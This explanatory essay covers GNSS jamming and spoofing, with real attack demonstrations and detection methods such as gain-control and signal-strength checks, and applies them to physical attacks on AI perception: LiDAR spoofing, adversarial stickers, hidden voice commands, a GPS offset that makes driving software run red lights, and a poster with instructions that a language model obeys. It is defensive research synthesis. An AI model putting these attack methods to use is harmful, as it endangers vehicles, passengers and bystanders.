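# Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, and what its countermeasures suggest for detecting manipulated AI sensor inputs

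## How satellite positioning works and how it is jammed or faked

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a set of satellites that broadcast timed radio signals, which a receiver uses to compute its position and the time. The United States runs GPS, the European Union Galileo, Russia GLONASS and China BeiDou. Ships, aircraft and phones use these systems to find their position, while mobile networks, power grid monitors and automated stock trading systems use them to get accurate time.

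A receiver sends nothing to the satellites and computes everything from the radio signals that reach its antenna. Somebody with a transmitter can add to those signals without touching the receiver or its software, either to drown out the satellites (jamming) or to imitate them (spoofing). Engineers have studied defences against both for more than two decades and have learned which ones work and which fail. AI systems that act on cameras, microphones, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) are similarly exposed, because people nearby can change what those sensors pick up. It is therefore worth asking how much of the receiver's protection carries over to them.

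### From travel times to a position

Each satellite transmits a code, a fixed, repeating sequence of plus and minus values, along with data on its orbit and clock. The receiver generates its own copy of the code, shifts the copy in time until it lines up with the incoming one, and takes the shift as the signal's travel time. It then multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance.

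The catch is the receiver's clock. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a clock that is one microsecond off makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. Engineers therefore call the measured distance a pseudorange: the true distance plus the error of the receiver's clock. That error is the same for all satellites, so the receiver can treat it as one more quantity to solve for. Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Turbulence*, describe the result as a set of equations with four unknowns, namely three coordinates and a clock offset. For satellite $i$ the equation is

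$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{x} \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the pseudorange, $\mathbf{s}_i$ the satellite's known position, $\mathbf{x}$ the receiver's unknown position, $b$ the offset of its clock, $c$ the speed of light, and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever error the atmosphere, reflections and noise contribute. Four unknowns need four equations, hence at least four satellites. The receiver starts from a rough guess, computes the pseudoranges that the guess implies, and corrects the guess until they match the measured ones.

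With exactly four satellites, there is usually some position and time that fits the measurements perfectly, even if the measurements are false. With a fifth satellite, the measurements can disagree, and receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a test long used in aviation, checks whether they do.

### Why the signals are easy to override

The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the thermal noise, the random electrical noise present in any receiver. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes how receivers recover them. The central step is correlation, in which the receiver multiplies the incoming samples by its copy of a satellite's code and adds up the products. When the copy lines up with the code in the signal, the satellite's contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion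 to the number of samples $N$. The noise is positive about as often as negative, so its sum grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. Over enough samples the signal stands out as a peak, and the location of the peak gives the delay.

Correlation picks out any signal that carries the right code, whoever sent it, and the civil codes are public. *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, 2008) notes that a freely available interface document details the whole structure of the civil GPS signal. This openness lets any manufacturer build a receiver. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys) describes the data carried on the code as highly predictable, so they are no great obstacle to a spoofer either. Military GPS signals use encrypted codes, and Galileo has recently begun to sign its civil navigation data.

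An attacker also benefits from being closer to the receiver than the satellites are. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away delivers a million times the power it would deliver from a satellite's orbit. According to Felux and colleagues, the attacker's only basic limits are power and line of sight, which can stretch to about 300 miles for an aircraft at cruising altitude.

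### No answer, or a wrong one

Jamming means transmitting noise or other strong signals so that a receiver cannot use the true ones. The receiver loses the satellites and stops giving a position. Warner and Johnston (2003), in *GPS Spoofing Countermeasures*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, observed that receivers generally register jamming because of this loss, while spoofing is covert. When an airliner is jammed, its instruments show that it has no GPS position, and it navigates using ground beacons and inertial sensors, which track motion without outside signals but drift over time.

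Spoofing means transmitting false signals that the receiver takes for true ones. The receiver still computes a position as usual, and the display may look normal even though the position or time is wrong. Felux and colleagues consider spoofing generally more disruptive than jamming in aviation. When the GPS position is missing, the aircraft leaves it out of the estimate it forms by combining GPS with its other sensors, but an undetected false position corrupts that estimate.

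Spoofing can happen by accident. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, a signal leaked into the room from a simulator that had not been properly terminated. Argo and colleagues report that many phones within about ten metres locked onto the signal and showed the wrong date or time.

Meaconing is spoofing by recording true satellite signals and rebroadcasting them. The attacker need not understand the signals, which is why the method can work even against encrypted military ones. Suppose the relay's antenna stands at position $\mathbf{m}$ and the recorded signals reach the target with an extra delay $D$. Leaving out the small errors, the target measures

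$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{m} \rVert + c\,(b + D)$$

This has the same form as a genuine measurement. The receiver solves it and obtains the position of the relay's antenna and a time that is earlier than the true time by $D$, with all the pseudoranges consistent with one another. A simple relay cannot make a signal arrive early, and Psiaki and Humphreys show in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that neither can a more elaborate relay that delays each satellite's signal separately to produce a position of the attacker's choosing. Because every false signal arrives later than the true one, the computed time, the computed position or both must jump at the start of the attack.

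Jamming and spoofing can each cause both lost service and wrong positions. The Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes a laboratory test in which researchers jammed a certified aviation receiver. Its position error reached 1,000 feet before it lost the signal. Ten seconds later, with the jamming still on, the receiver marked its output as valid again and for about twenty seconds gave positions that were 2,000 feet off. In spoofing, a false signal that misleads one nearby receiver can deny service to many others over a much larger area. Whether the output comes with a warning is a more useful distinction, and it depends on the receiver's design as well as on the attack.

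### How a false signal takes over

A receiver already tracking the true satellites doesn't switch to false signals just because they are present. Psiaki and Humphreys describe two main ways to make it switch.

One way to spoof a receiver is to jam it until it loses the satellites and has to search for them again. If the false signals are much stronger than the true ones at that point, the receiver will most likely lock onto the false ones. This takes little skill, but it causes an outage, and afterwards the receiver's time often jumps because the attacker has not synchronised the false signals with the real ones. Humphreys and colleagues thought software alone could easily detect such attacks, but noted that the civil receivers then on sale had no such software.

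The other way is gradual. The attacker sends false signals that line up with the true ones at the target's antenna, waits for the receiver to track them instead, and then slowly shifts them. The receiver never loses its signals. This is much harder for the attacker, who must receive the true signals and know where the target's antenna is and how it is moving.

In either case, a competent attacker computes all the false delays from a single false position and time. Substituting a false $\mathbf{x}$ and a false $b$ into the pseudorange equation gives a complete set of pseudoranges that agree with one another. The residuals, the parts of the measurements that the best-fitting position leaves unexplained, stay as small as they would be without an attack. RAIM checks the residuals, so it does not detect the attack. Such attacks are self-consistent, meaning that their false inputs all agree on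 the same false state, and they are hard to detect with nearly any check that compares inputs with each other.

### From a warning to a daily occurrence

For a long time, specialists could describe the danger of spoofing, but nobody could point to an example. The Volpe Center's study followed from a presidential commission's concern about a plan to make GPS the sole basis of US radionavigation by 2010. It warned that GPS was becoming a "tempting target" for hostile individuals, groups and countries. Official reports described foreign interest in spoofing technology, but the Volpe Center knew of no existing spoofing devices and found almost no public test results on how commercial receivers would respond to them.

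Seven years later, Humphreys and colleagues asked four makers of high-quality receivers what they had done about the problem. All four knew of it, but none had added even rudimentary countermeasures. They doubted that the threat was serious and said any remedy would have to be inexpensive. The researchers then built a portable spoofer themselves, reasoning that only building one would show which parts of an attack are hard and therefore which defences deserve priority.

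*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a University of Texas team tested an improved version of its spoofer at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico in June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The team targeted the university's own small unmanned helicopter, which was hovering about 60 feet up and some 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, so its autopilot flew it down, with a safety pilot standing by. The helicopter took its height from an altimeter and ignored the GPS height, but the software that combined its sensors used the vertical speed from GPS, and this was enough to bring the aircraft down.

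A year later, in the Mediterranean, Bhatti and Humphreys tried the gradual approach on a 65-metre yacht, with the captain's cooperation. They made the ship's displayed position drift sideways at half a metre per second, which looks like the effect of an ocean current. The captain steered to correct for the drift, which took the yacht out of its corridor of 200 metres to either side while the chart still showed it inside. The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed, which compares GPS with the ship's heading and speed. It did not catch the gradual stage before the ship was 200 metres off course, but it did much better when they made the drift four times faster.

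These were all controlled experiments. Iran claimed in 2011 that it had captured an American surveillance drone by spoofing, but Shepard and colleagues thought this highly questionable. In 2016 Psiaki and Humphreys still wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence" that malicious spoofing had ever happened. They recommended cheap defences anyway, reasoning that it is sensible to take precautions before the first attack.

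That statement is now badly out of date. Widespread spoofing of civil aircraft began in the autumn of 2023, according to Felux and colleagues, who detect it from the positions aircraft broadcast to air traffic control. They counted between 1,000 and 1,500 spoofed flights a day around May 2024. Most of these aircraft presumably had no part in the war that prompted the spoofing. By September the daily count had fallen below 500, mainly because spoofing declined in the Middle East and over the Black Sea, where traffic is dense.

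The figures since then point in different directions:

- In 2025 interference affected more than 1,500 flights a day, and more than 122,000 in the first four months, according to Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*. The two numbers sit awkwardly together, since 122,000 flights in four months is about 1,000 a day. They also cover interference in general, so they do not continue the 2024 count of spoofed flights.
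- At sea, malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, an eightfold increase on the first quarter. The figure appears in ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026), an article by the European Space Agency, which links to the monitoring company GPSPatron for it.
- Latvia's state air navigation service gave its own counts to the national news agency for LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). It recorded 26 GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025. The first ten months of 2026 brought 848, a fall of 27.7% on the same months of 2025, though still more than in the whole of 2024.

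None of these figures is a complete count. Maps and counts that rely on aircraft broadcasts cover only the places where aircraft fly, and Barodzka warns infrastructure operators against treating them as a picture of conditions on the ground. Official monitoring also has gaps. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined means of detecting all such radio threats in real time. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but interference has clearly grown from a handful of staged demonstrations to something that airline crews meet every day. This growth has produced a great deal of experience of defences under real attack.

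### The argument from navigation to AI

Whether any of that experience helps with AI depends on four premises, which hold reasonably well for satellite navigation but could each fail separately for AI.

1. **An AI perception system, like a receiver, infers a hidden state from signals that outsiders can alter.** A receiver has no direct access to its position and works it out from delays. A self-driving car's software has no direct access to the fact that a pedestrian is ahead and works it out from pixels and laser echoes. The likeness is closest when an attacker sends false energy into a sensor. It is looser when the attacker puts up a real object that the sensor registers correctly and the model misinterprets.

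2. **True inputs obey constraints that are costly to fake together.** Genuine satellite signals come from many directions at once, at a predictable strength, with delays that fit one position and a clock that does not jump. Psiaki and Humphreys ranked thirteen kinds of attack and thirteen kinds of detection by cost, and the cheaper attacks generally break at least one of these constraints. Cost is the right word, because the constraints do not make faking impossible: the two authors concede that most defences would fail against an attacker with a very large budget. For AI the doubt starts earlier. Physics fixes what a satellite signal should look like quite exactly, and nobody has a comparable specification for a street.

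3. **The defender can check those constraints without relying on the suspect inputs.** Ships carry a second GPS receiver in case the first one breaks, but the same false signals mislead both. "Fraud is different from faults," as Bhatti and Humphreys put it. A useful check needs something the attacker has not reached, such as a gyrocompass or a log that measures speed through the water. Even then the independence is a matter of degree, and the same authors acknowledge that an attacker could deceive a ship's radar and acoustic sensors as well.

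4. **An alarm leaves something safe to do.** An airliner without GPS can still navigate, less precisely, by ground beacons and inertial sensors. After the White Sands test Shepard and colleagues asked for drones that could detect spoofing and also had a mode for flying without GPS, since detection alone leaves the aircraft in the air with no position it can use. A car in fast traffic whose cameras have become suspect may have no substitute that is nearly as good, and stopping there is dangerous too.

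## What an attacker who controls only the surroundings can change

An environment attacker can change what a system senses but cannot touch its software, its model or the data that trained the model. The spoofers at White Sands and in the Mediterranean fit this description, and so does somebody who puts stickers on a stop sign. To see how their methods differ, let $w$ be the state of the surroundings, $e$ any energy the attacker sends into the sensor, $h$ the sensor, and $f_\theta$ the model, whose parameters $\theta$ come from training. The sensor produces a reading $z$, and the model turns it into an output $y$, such as "pedestrian ahead":

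$$z = h(w, e), \qquad y = f_\theta(z)$$

The environment attacker chooses $w$ and $e$. Poisoning the training data or altering the model changes $f_\theta$ instead, and an intruder inside the computer overwrites $z$ after the sensor produces it.

Published threat models put the boundary in much the same place. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, drones and other robotic vehicles, assumes an adversary who cannot access the vehicle and can only alter its environment or interfere with its sensor data. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) separates "physical" attacks from "on-signal" ones, which edit the data inside the system. It leaves on-signal attacks to computer security, since anyone who can edit captured data already has complete access.

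Researchers still often edit $z$ by changing pixels or laser points in recorded data, because this is much cheaper than testing on a road. A result obtained this way applies to an environment attacker only if some physical $w$ or $e$ would produce the same reading.

Environment attackers are defined by their access, so some attacks that use an object in the street are still beyond them. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, include research in which an ordinary traffic cone makes a lane detector fail, but only because somebody has slipped doctored examples into the training data, which an environment attacker could not have done. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note that most studies let the attacker learn about the target beforehand from an identical device or its documentation, so an environment attacker may know the model very well despite having limited access.

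### False signals and misleading scenes

A false signal is energy sent into a sensor so that it reports something that is not there. A LiDAR calculates the distance to a surface as $c\tau/2$, where $\tau$ is the time a pulse takes to return, so an attacker who sends back a pulse with a chosen delay creates a point at a chosen distance. This is close to what a GNSS spoofer does with pseudoranges. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the attack works because the false signal arrives through the same physical channel as the true one, and the sensor processes it as legitimate. Sound near the resonant frequency of a gyroscope's tiny moving parts can shake them, making the gyroscope report rotation while the vehicle is steady.

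In a misleading scene, the sensor correctly records a real object or marking, but the model misinterprets it. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a model mistake it for a speed limit sign, even though the camera image is accurate. Another example is a poster with written instructions that a language model reads and obeys.

An attacker can fool either a microphone or the speech recogniser that processes its output. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS* (Panoff, Dutta and colleagues) describes voice commands carried by ultrasound or a laser beam, which the microphone wrongly converts into speech. It also describes commands hidden in a song. The microphone records the sound correctly, but the speech recogniser detects words where people hear music.

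GNSS spoofing always relies on false signals. A receiver computes its position from signal delays using known equations, so there is no trained model that could misread a correct measurement. The receiver's checks therefore test whether the incoming signal has a plausible strength, timing and direction. A sticker on a stop sign passes every such check, because the camera receives ordinary daylight reflected from a real surface. To detect the sticker, a defender has to check whether the model's conclusion fits other evidence, such as a map that shows a stop sign at that junction. Experience from satellite navigation should therefore help most against attacks that feed false signals to a sensor.

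### Where the published taxonomies draw their lines

The two-way split is a simplification, and none of the published schemes matches it exactly. Panoff and colleagues assign an attack to the "reception" stage if it uses a route by which the sensor is meant to receive information, and to the "perception" stage if it exploits a design oversight. The perception stage therefore includes both sound aimed at a gyroscope and adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes computed to mislead a model. Xu and colleagues call nearly everything "spoofing", including stickers, but leave out jamming, which they consider crude and easy to detect. Khan and colleagues come closest by distinguishing a "physical-world" attack surface from a "sensor" one, although they list one attack that projects light at cameras under both.

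| Attack | Panoff and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS spoofing | Reception | Spoofing | Sensor | False signal |
| Sound aimed at a gyroscope | Perception | Spoofing | Sensor | False signal |
| Laser dazzling a camera | Reception | Left out as jamming | Sensor | Closest to jamming |
| Sticker on a traffic sign | Perception | Spoofing | Physical-world | Misleading scene |

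Xiao and colleagues classify flaws in sensor hardware. A flaw is "out-of-range" if the sensor reacts to the right type of energy at the wrong strength or frequency, and "cross-field" if it reacts to the wrong type, as when a microphone picks up laser light. They exclude physical adversarial examples such as stickers because these exploit no flaw in the sensor. This exclusion doesn't separate misleading scenes from false signals, because by their definition a careful GNSS spoofer exploits no such flaw either. The false signals have the right frequency and a normal strength, and the receiver processes them as designed.

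Classifying attacks by the hardware flaws they exploit helps engineers design sensors. For choosing checks, it is more useful to know whether the reading itself is false or only its interpretation, because that determines where to look for evidence.

### Cases that test the distinction

An image projected on a road is a misleading scene, even though it is made of light, because the light really falls on the road, where a pedestrian would see the same picture the camera records. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, nevertheless classifies projected traffic signs as spoofing. If the attacker instead shines the projector into the lens, the result is a false signal, because the camera shows shapes that are not in the street. Infrared light on a sign is an intermediate case. The light is really there, but a camera meant to record visible colours shows a mark that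 no person can see. It seems better to count this as a false signal, since the reading departs from what the sensor is supposed to measure.

Dazzling a camera with a laser is most like jamming, because the light carries no particular content. Modas and colleagues report experiments in which a laser beam pointed directly at a camera blinded it completely for about three seconds. Partial blinding is harder to detect. If glare covers only the part of the image that contains a pedestrian, the rest looks normal, and the software may report a clear road instead of a fault. The aviation receiver that marked its output valid during jamming failed in the same way.

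*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies how mirrors can deceive LiDAR. The sensor receives its own pulses, reflected by a real mirror, but it calculates positions as if the light had travelled out and back in a straight line, so it places the reflected surface where there is nothing. The reading is a false signal even though the attacker emitted nothing.

Suppose a fishing crew wants to fish in a closed area but must carry a tracker that reports the boat's position to the authorities. The crew are environment attackers if they transmit false satellite signals to the tracker's antenna, even though they own the boat, but not if they open the tracker and edit the stored positions. Unusually, the victim is on shore while the attacker sits next to the device. The crew can shield the antenna from the true signals and keep up the deception for weeks, and nobody aboard will act on an alarm. Most defences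 rely on the operator wanting the system to perceive correctly. That assumption holds for a self-driving car's front camera, but perhaps not for a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is awake.

### A false position that misdirects a camera

In one published case the attacker sends a false signal to one sensor and the error appears in another. Tang, Shen and Chen, in *Fooling Perception via Location*, a workshop paper from 2021, studied how Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, finds traffic lights. A camera image may contain several lights, and the car needs the one that governs its own lane. The software therefore proceeds in steps:

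1. It looks up the light's position on a detailed map.
2. From the car's estimated position, it computes where in the image that light should appear.
3. It cuts out a rectangle around that spot, with some margin for error.
4. One neural network finds the lights inside the rectangle and another classifies their colours.
5. The software takes the light closest to the expected spot as the answer.

Every step after the first depends on the estimated position. If that estimate is off by $d$ to the side and the light is $L$ ahead, the software searches for the light in a direction that is off by about $\arctan(d/L)$. When the light is 25 metres away, a three-metre error shifts the direction by almost seven degrees.

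The researchers ran Apollo in a driving simulator, on a road with a red light at the first junction and a green one at the second. Without an attack, the car always stopped at the red light. When they shifted its GPS position three metres sideways, the rectangle missed the red light and took in the green one behind it, and the car drove through the red in all five runs. Shifts of two metres or less had no effect because the red light stayed inside the rectangle. Shifts above 4.5 metres left both lights outside it, and the car stopped, as it does when the map shows a light that the camera cannot find. An attacker can also use this rule to stop the car at a green light, which a five-metre shift did every time.

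These success rates come from very few runs with one driving system. Tang and colleagues added the offset in software rather than transmitting a radio signal, and the car relied on GPS alone for its position. They acknowledge that a simpler attack on such a car would shift its reported position to a road without traffic lights. More advanced self-driving cars mostly combine GPS with LiDAR, which makes the position harder to shift, although they cite earlier work that moved such a combined estimate by as much as ten metres.

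The distinction between false signals and misleading scenes has to be applied to each sensor separately here. The GPS receiver gets a false signal, while the camera accurately records an unaltered scene. The model even reads a light's colour correctly, but it reads the wrong light. Xu and colleagues assign the study its own attack path, in which a false position changes what the vehicle perceives around it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *SoK* that object detection, the forecasting of other vehicles' movements and route planning all depend on the car's estimate of its own position. A camera and a GPS receiver are not independent sources of evidence if the software uses one to decide where to look with the other.

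A three-metre error is small for satellite navigation among tall buildings, so a check that flags only large jumps would miss it.

### Whether the error reaches the wheels

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 17 cover attacks on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, seven on radar, and seven on systems that fuse several sensors. In 41 studies, the attacker manipulates the sensor's raw input. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world testing, and the others rely on simulators and recorded data, so at most 15 can have shown an attack on a moving vehicle.

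Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers to identify the conditions that must hold for an attack on a sensor to change a vehicle's behaviour. For each attack, they drew a graph from the first false reading through the software modules to a consequence such as braking, and labelled each link with the condition under which the error passes. Two experts drew every graph independently and then reconciled their versions. The graphs reflect informed judgement rather than measurements, but they show several points where an attack can fail.

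Data from other sensors may override the false data. If an attacker removes a car from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system that fuses sensors. Even less research covers attacks on several sensors at once.

Many attacks also have to last for several frames, because driving software follows objects from one frame to the next and tolerates an occasional miss. Hiding a pedestrian for a single frame achieves little. If an attack worked in 90% of frames, independently each time, it would succeed in six consecutive frames only 53% of the time. Real frames are not independent, but one experiment in the review found that sustaining a false forecast over six frames was much harder than producing it once. To force an emergency stop, a false object must also appear close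 by, where LiDAR records many points and a convincing fake is hardest to make.

An attack that works on a simplified test system can fail on a more complete one. In one physical demonstration, objects placed around a parked car caused LiDAR errors that led the prediction software to forecast that the parked car would move, and the victim vehicle braked. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack would fail on the Apollo driving system, which does not forecast the motion of stationary objects.

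Later modules can also make an error worse. A tracker that keeps a real object through a brief missed detection will also keep a false one when the attack fails for a few frames. A forecasting module can predict an imminent collision with a false car at medium range, so the attacker doesn't have to fake a nearby object, which is harder. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier findings that small perception errors can cause disproportionately large control failures. A detector's error rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger and can overstate or understate it.

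Motion adds a difficulty of its own. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, lists the ability to attack a moving vehicle as a separate capability, because the attacker must keep the false signal matched to the vehicle's movement. The published demonstrations come with tight limits:

- *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from the LiDAR of a moving car. In one scenario it succeeded 167 times out of 200, with the car below 10 km/h for safety and the attacker within four metres.
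- *SLAMSpoof* (2025) notes that nobody had previously shown a successful LiDAR spoofing attack on a driving vehicle that finds its position by matching laser scans. Its own attack assumes a vehicle on a known route that uses LiDAR alone, without GNSS or inertial sensors to contradict it.
- The ultrasonic and radar attacks that Modas and colleagues describe apply only to slowly moving vehicles.

These speeds partly reflect what researchers can do safely, so they don't establish an upper limit. *Seeing is Deceiving* already cites a 2025 paper on LiDAR spoofing at high speed and long distance.

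Studies done only in simulation are perhaps more reliable than the reviews suggest, at least about the first step of an attack, its effect on localization or object detection. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) attacked LiDAR localization on recorded data, in driving software and in a physical setting, and found highly consistent effects. It sensibly advises manufacturers not to rely on simulation alone, although the agreement among its three results does not itself support that advice. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) simulated the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference produces in camera images, and object detectors lost accuracy in much the same pattern as with real interference. Neither comparison went beyond localization or detection. The GNSS experiments on a helicopter and a yacht are still better examples of how an attack changes a real vehicle's behaviour than most of the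 AI literature offers.

### Malicious use

Malicious use is best documented in satellite navigation, where interference affects aircraft and ships daily. Panoff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people believed GPS jamming and spoofing had caused several ship collisions.

The reviews do not show how often people maliciously attack cameras, LiDAR, radar and microphones, because they cover research papers rather than incident reports. Khan and colleagues mention 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure covers crashes in general and is not evidence of attacks. Panoff and colleagues think malicious hackers probably know of sensor weaknesses that academics have not found, which is a reasonable guess.

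Attacks meant for somebody else can also affect an AI system that uses GNSS, as they already affect airliners. A delivery drone or self-driving car within range of the same transmitters would receive the same false signals.

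## Signal strength checks and tests for abnormal inputs

Jamming or spoofing a receiver requires sending energy into the radio band, so the simplest check is to measure how much arrives. Receivers already compute the carrier-to-noise-density ratio (C/N0) for each satellite they track, which is the strength of that satellite's signal relative to the noise. They also react to the total power in the band, including satellite signals, noise and any other transmissions. Engineers express both in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 3 dB roughly doubles the power and an increase of 10 dB multiplies it by ten.

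Borowski, Isoz and colleagues explain in *Detecting False Signals with Automatic Gain Control* how a receiver's automatic gain control (AGC) responds to total power. The AGC is an amplifier in front of the converter that turns the incoming signal into numbers. The converter works best over a limited range, so the AGC raises its gain for a weak input and lowers it for a strong one. The gain is normally steady because satellite signals are weaker than thermal noise, which hardly changes, so a drop in gain means that something else is transmitting.

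Borowski and colleagues tested the AGC as an alarm on a test range in northern Sweden. They drove two receivers along four kilometres of road towards a hilltop repeater, a simple device for meaconing. The alarm threshold was two standard deviations below the average gain, measured over 72 hours on a roof in Colorado. The gain in both receivers fell below it well before they reported a wrong position. The better receiver later lost its position for 30 seconds and then reported the location of the repeater's antenna, although the car was still moving. If the readings were normally distributed, about one in 44 would trigger a false alarm at this threshold. The gain also rose on warm days, because heat made the amplifier inside the antenna less efficient.

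Automatic gain control (AGC) reacts to any added power, so it cannot distinguish a spoofer from a jammer. Argo and colleagues add that AGC readings vary widely between phones.

The carrier-to-noise density ratio (C/N0) alone misses weak jamming. *GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC) and Carrier-to-Noise Ratio Density* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers raised the jamming power by 5 dB from one interval to the next. An alarm based on C/N0 missed the two weakest of seven intervals, while one based on the AGC flagged all seven. The AGC result is weak evidence, because the researchers used the AGC's response to decide when an alarm was due. C/N0 also falls when a building blocks a satellite, and a spoofer can add just enough noise to keep C/N0 normal.

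Together, the two measures show how strong the tracked signal is. Let $C$ be the power of that signal, $N_0$ the natural noise per hertz, and $I$ the interference per hertz that somebody adds. The receiver measures C/N0 as $C/(N_0+I)$ and the received power, per hertz, as roughly $N_0+I$. Multiplying the two gives $C$, and on the decibel scale multiplication becomes addition:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{C}{N_0+I} \;+\; 10\log_{10}(N_0+I) \;=\; 10\log_{10} C$$

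Jamming increases $I$, so the received power rises, C/N0 falls by the same number of decibels, and their sum does not change. If the receiver instead tracks a false signal twice as strong as the true one, the sum rises by 3 dB, no matter how much noise the spoofer adds to hide it.

The check fails against a spoofer whose signals are barely stronger than the true ones. Suppose ten false signals arrive at a typical strength of 45 dB-Hz, the unit of C/N0. They raise the total power by only about 0.6 dB across the roughly two megahertz that the civil GPS code occupies. Psiaki and Humphreys treat a sudden rise as suspicious mainly above 1 or 2 dB. They advise combining power monitoring with a search for the distortion that appears when true and false signals of similar strength overlap. A power alarm can also come too late, because the spoofer can lower the power once the receiver has followed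 the false signals away from the true ones.

### Noticing interference and naming it

Most real spoofing is cruder than that. It covers a wide area, and one transmitter cannot match the expected signal strength everywhere. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, Kriezis, Chen and colleagues used receivers that cost less than 400 dollars to test how well the two-measure check works against such attacks. They would like airports to place dozens of these receivers around their grounds. Madrid's airport has nine monitoring stations, most of which can find the direction of a transmitter. Such a system costs millions of euros and can still miss a weak jammer inside the perimeter.

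The AGC in these receivers changes in coarse steps, and strong interference drives it to its limit. The team therefore used another output, a spectrum that shows the power in slices 500 kHz wide. They removed the effect of the AGC, corrected for temperature with more than 300,000 readings, and weighted each slice by its share of the GPS signal. Finally, they calibrated the result against a noise source in the laboratory, where C/N0 fell by about 1 dB for every 1 dB of added power, as the equation predicts.

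The alarm threshold is based on data from ten days without interference, to which a normal distribution wide enough to cover all of the data was fitted. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most one in a million each second, or about one false alarm every 12 days, the alarm goes off only when the received power exceeds its usual level by 1.92 dB.

A separate rule distinguishes jamming from spoofing. The C/N0 of GPS satellites varies considerably even without interference because they move across the sky. The team therefore preferred geostationary satellites, which broadcast corrections to GPS from a fixed point in the sky and have a much steadier C/N0. The rule adds a 3 dB margin for C/N0 to the 1.92 dB margin for power. To indicate spoofing, the sum of the two measures must exceed its usual value by about 4.9 dB, which requires a false signal roughly three times as strong as the true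 one.

The team tested both rules at Jammertest, an event held each September in Bleik, Norway, where organisers transmit real interference on a published schedule. On the first day of the 2024 event, the organisers used 50-watt jammers. On the second day, they rebroadcast satellite signals at 1 or 10 watts, sometimes after a period of jamming. The thresholds came from California, and the receivers adjusted automatically to the normal levels in Norway.

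The receivers noticed interference more than 99% of the time on both days. For the rebroadcast signals, a form of spoofing, the results were as follows, in percent of the time:

| Receiver | Noticed interference | Called it spoofing, using a geostationary satellite | Called it spoofing, using GPS satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 65.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 66.7 | 2.9 |

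For nearly all the remaining time, they classified the spoofing as jamming, mainly because the receivers often never switched to the false signals. In two of the seven spoofing scenarios, the receiver the team presents in detail tracked no false signals, and in the other five the rule identified the attack correctly.

Another reason the GPS results are worse is that normal GPS readings vary so much that the rule needs a wide margin, and the false GPS signals that the receivers did track were still within the range expected under jamming. This is a serious weakness because the rule would have to rely on GPS readings against an attacker who imitates only GPS. The geostationary satellite helped only because the organisers rebroadcast its signal along with all the others.

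Jamming was easier to identify, but one receiver, when using the geostationary satellite, mistook two kinds of jamming for spoofing about half the time. One was a swept tone, and the other was a signal with a satellite-like code, whose structure is too fine to show up in 500 kHz slices. The false alarm target also looks optimistic. Between tests, the receivers reported interference 0.1% to 0.8% of the time, at least a thousand times the intended rate, although the team attributes most of these false alarms to slow reactions when a test began or ended.

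A receiver can notice a disturbance just by knowing what is normal, but to identify the cause it also needs a measurement that differs between the possible causes. If the receiver never tracked a spoofer's false signals, they affected it only as noise, so it had no such measurement and "jamming" fairly describes the effect. Calling an attack jamming is dangerous when the receiver is computing a false position from it.

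A user may not need to know whether the interference is jamming or spoofing. Borowski and colleagues recommend distrusting the position after any power alarm and switching to other navigation sources, which makes a spoofer no more harmful than a jammer. This works as long as the spoofer's power is noticeable.

### Detectors for unusual images

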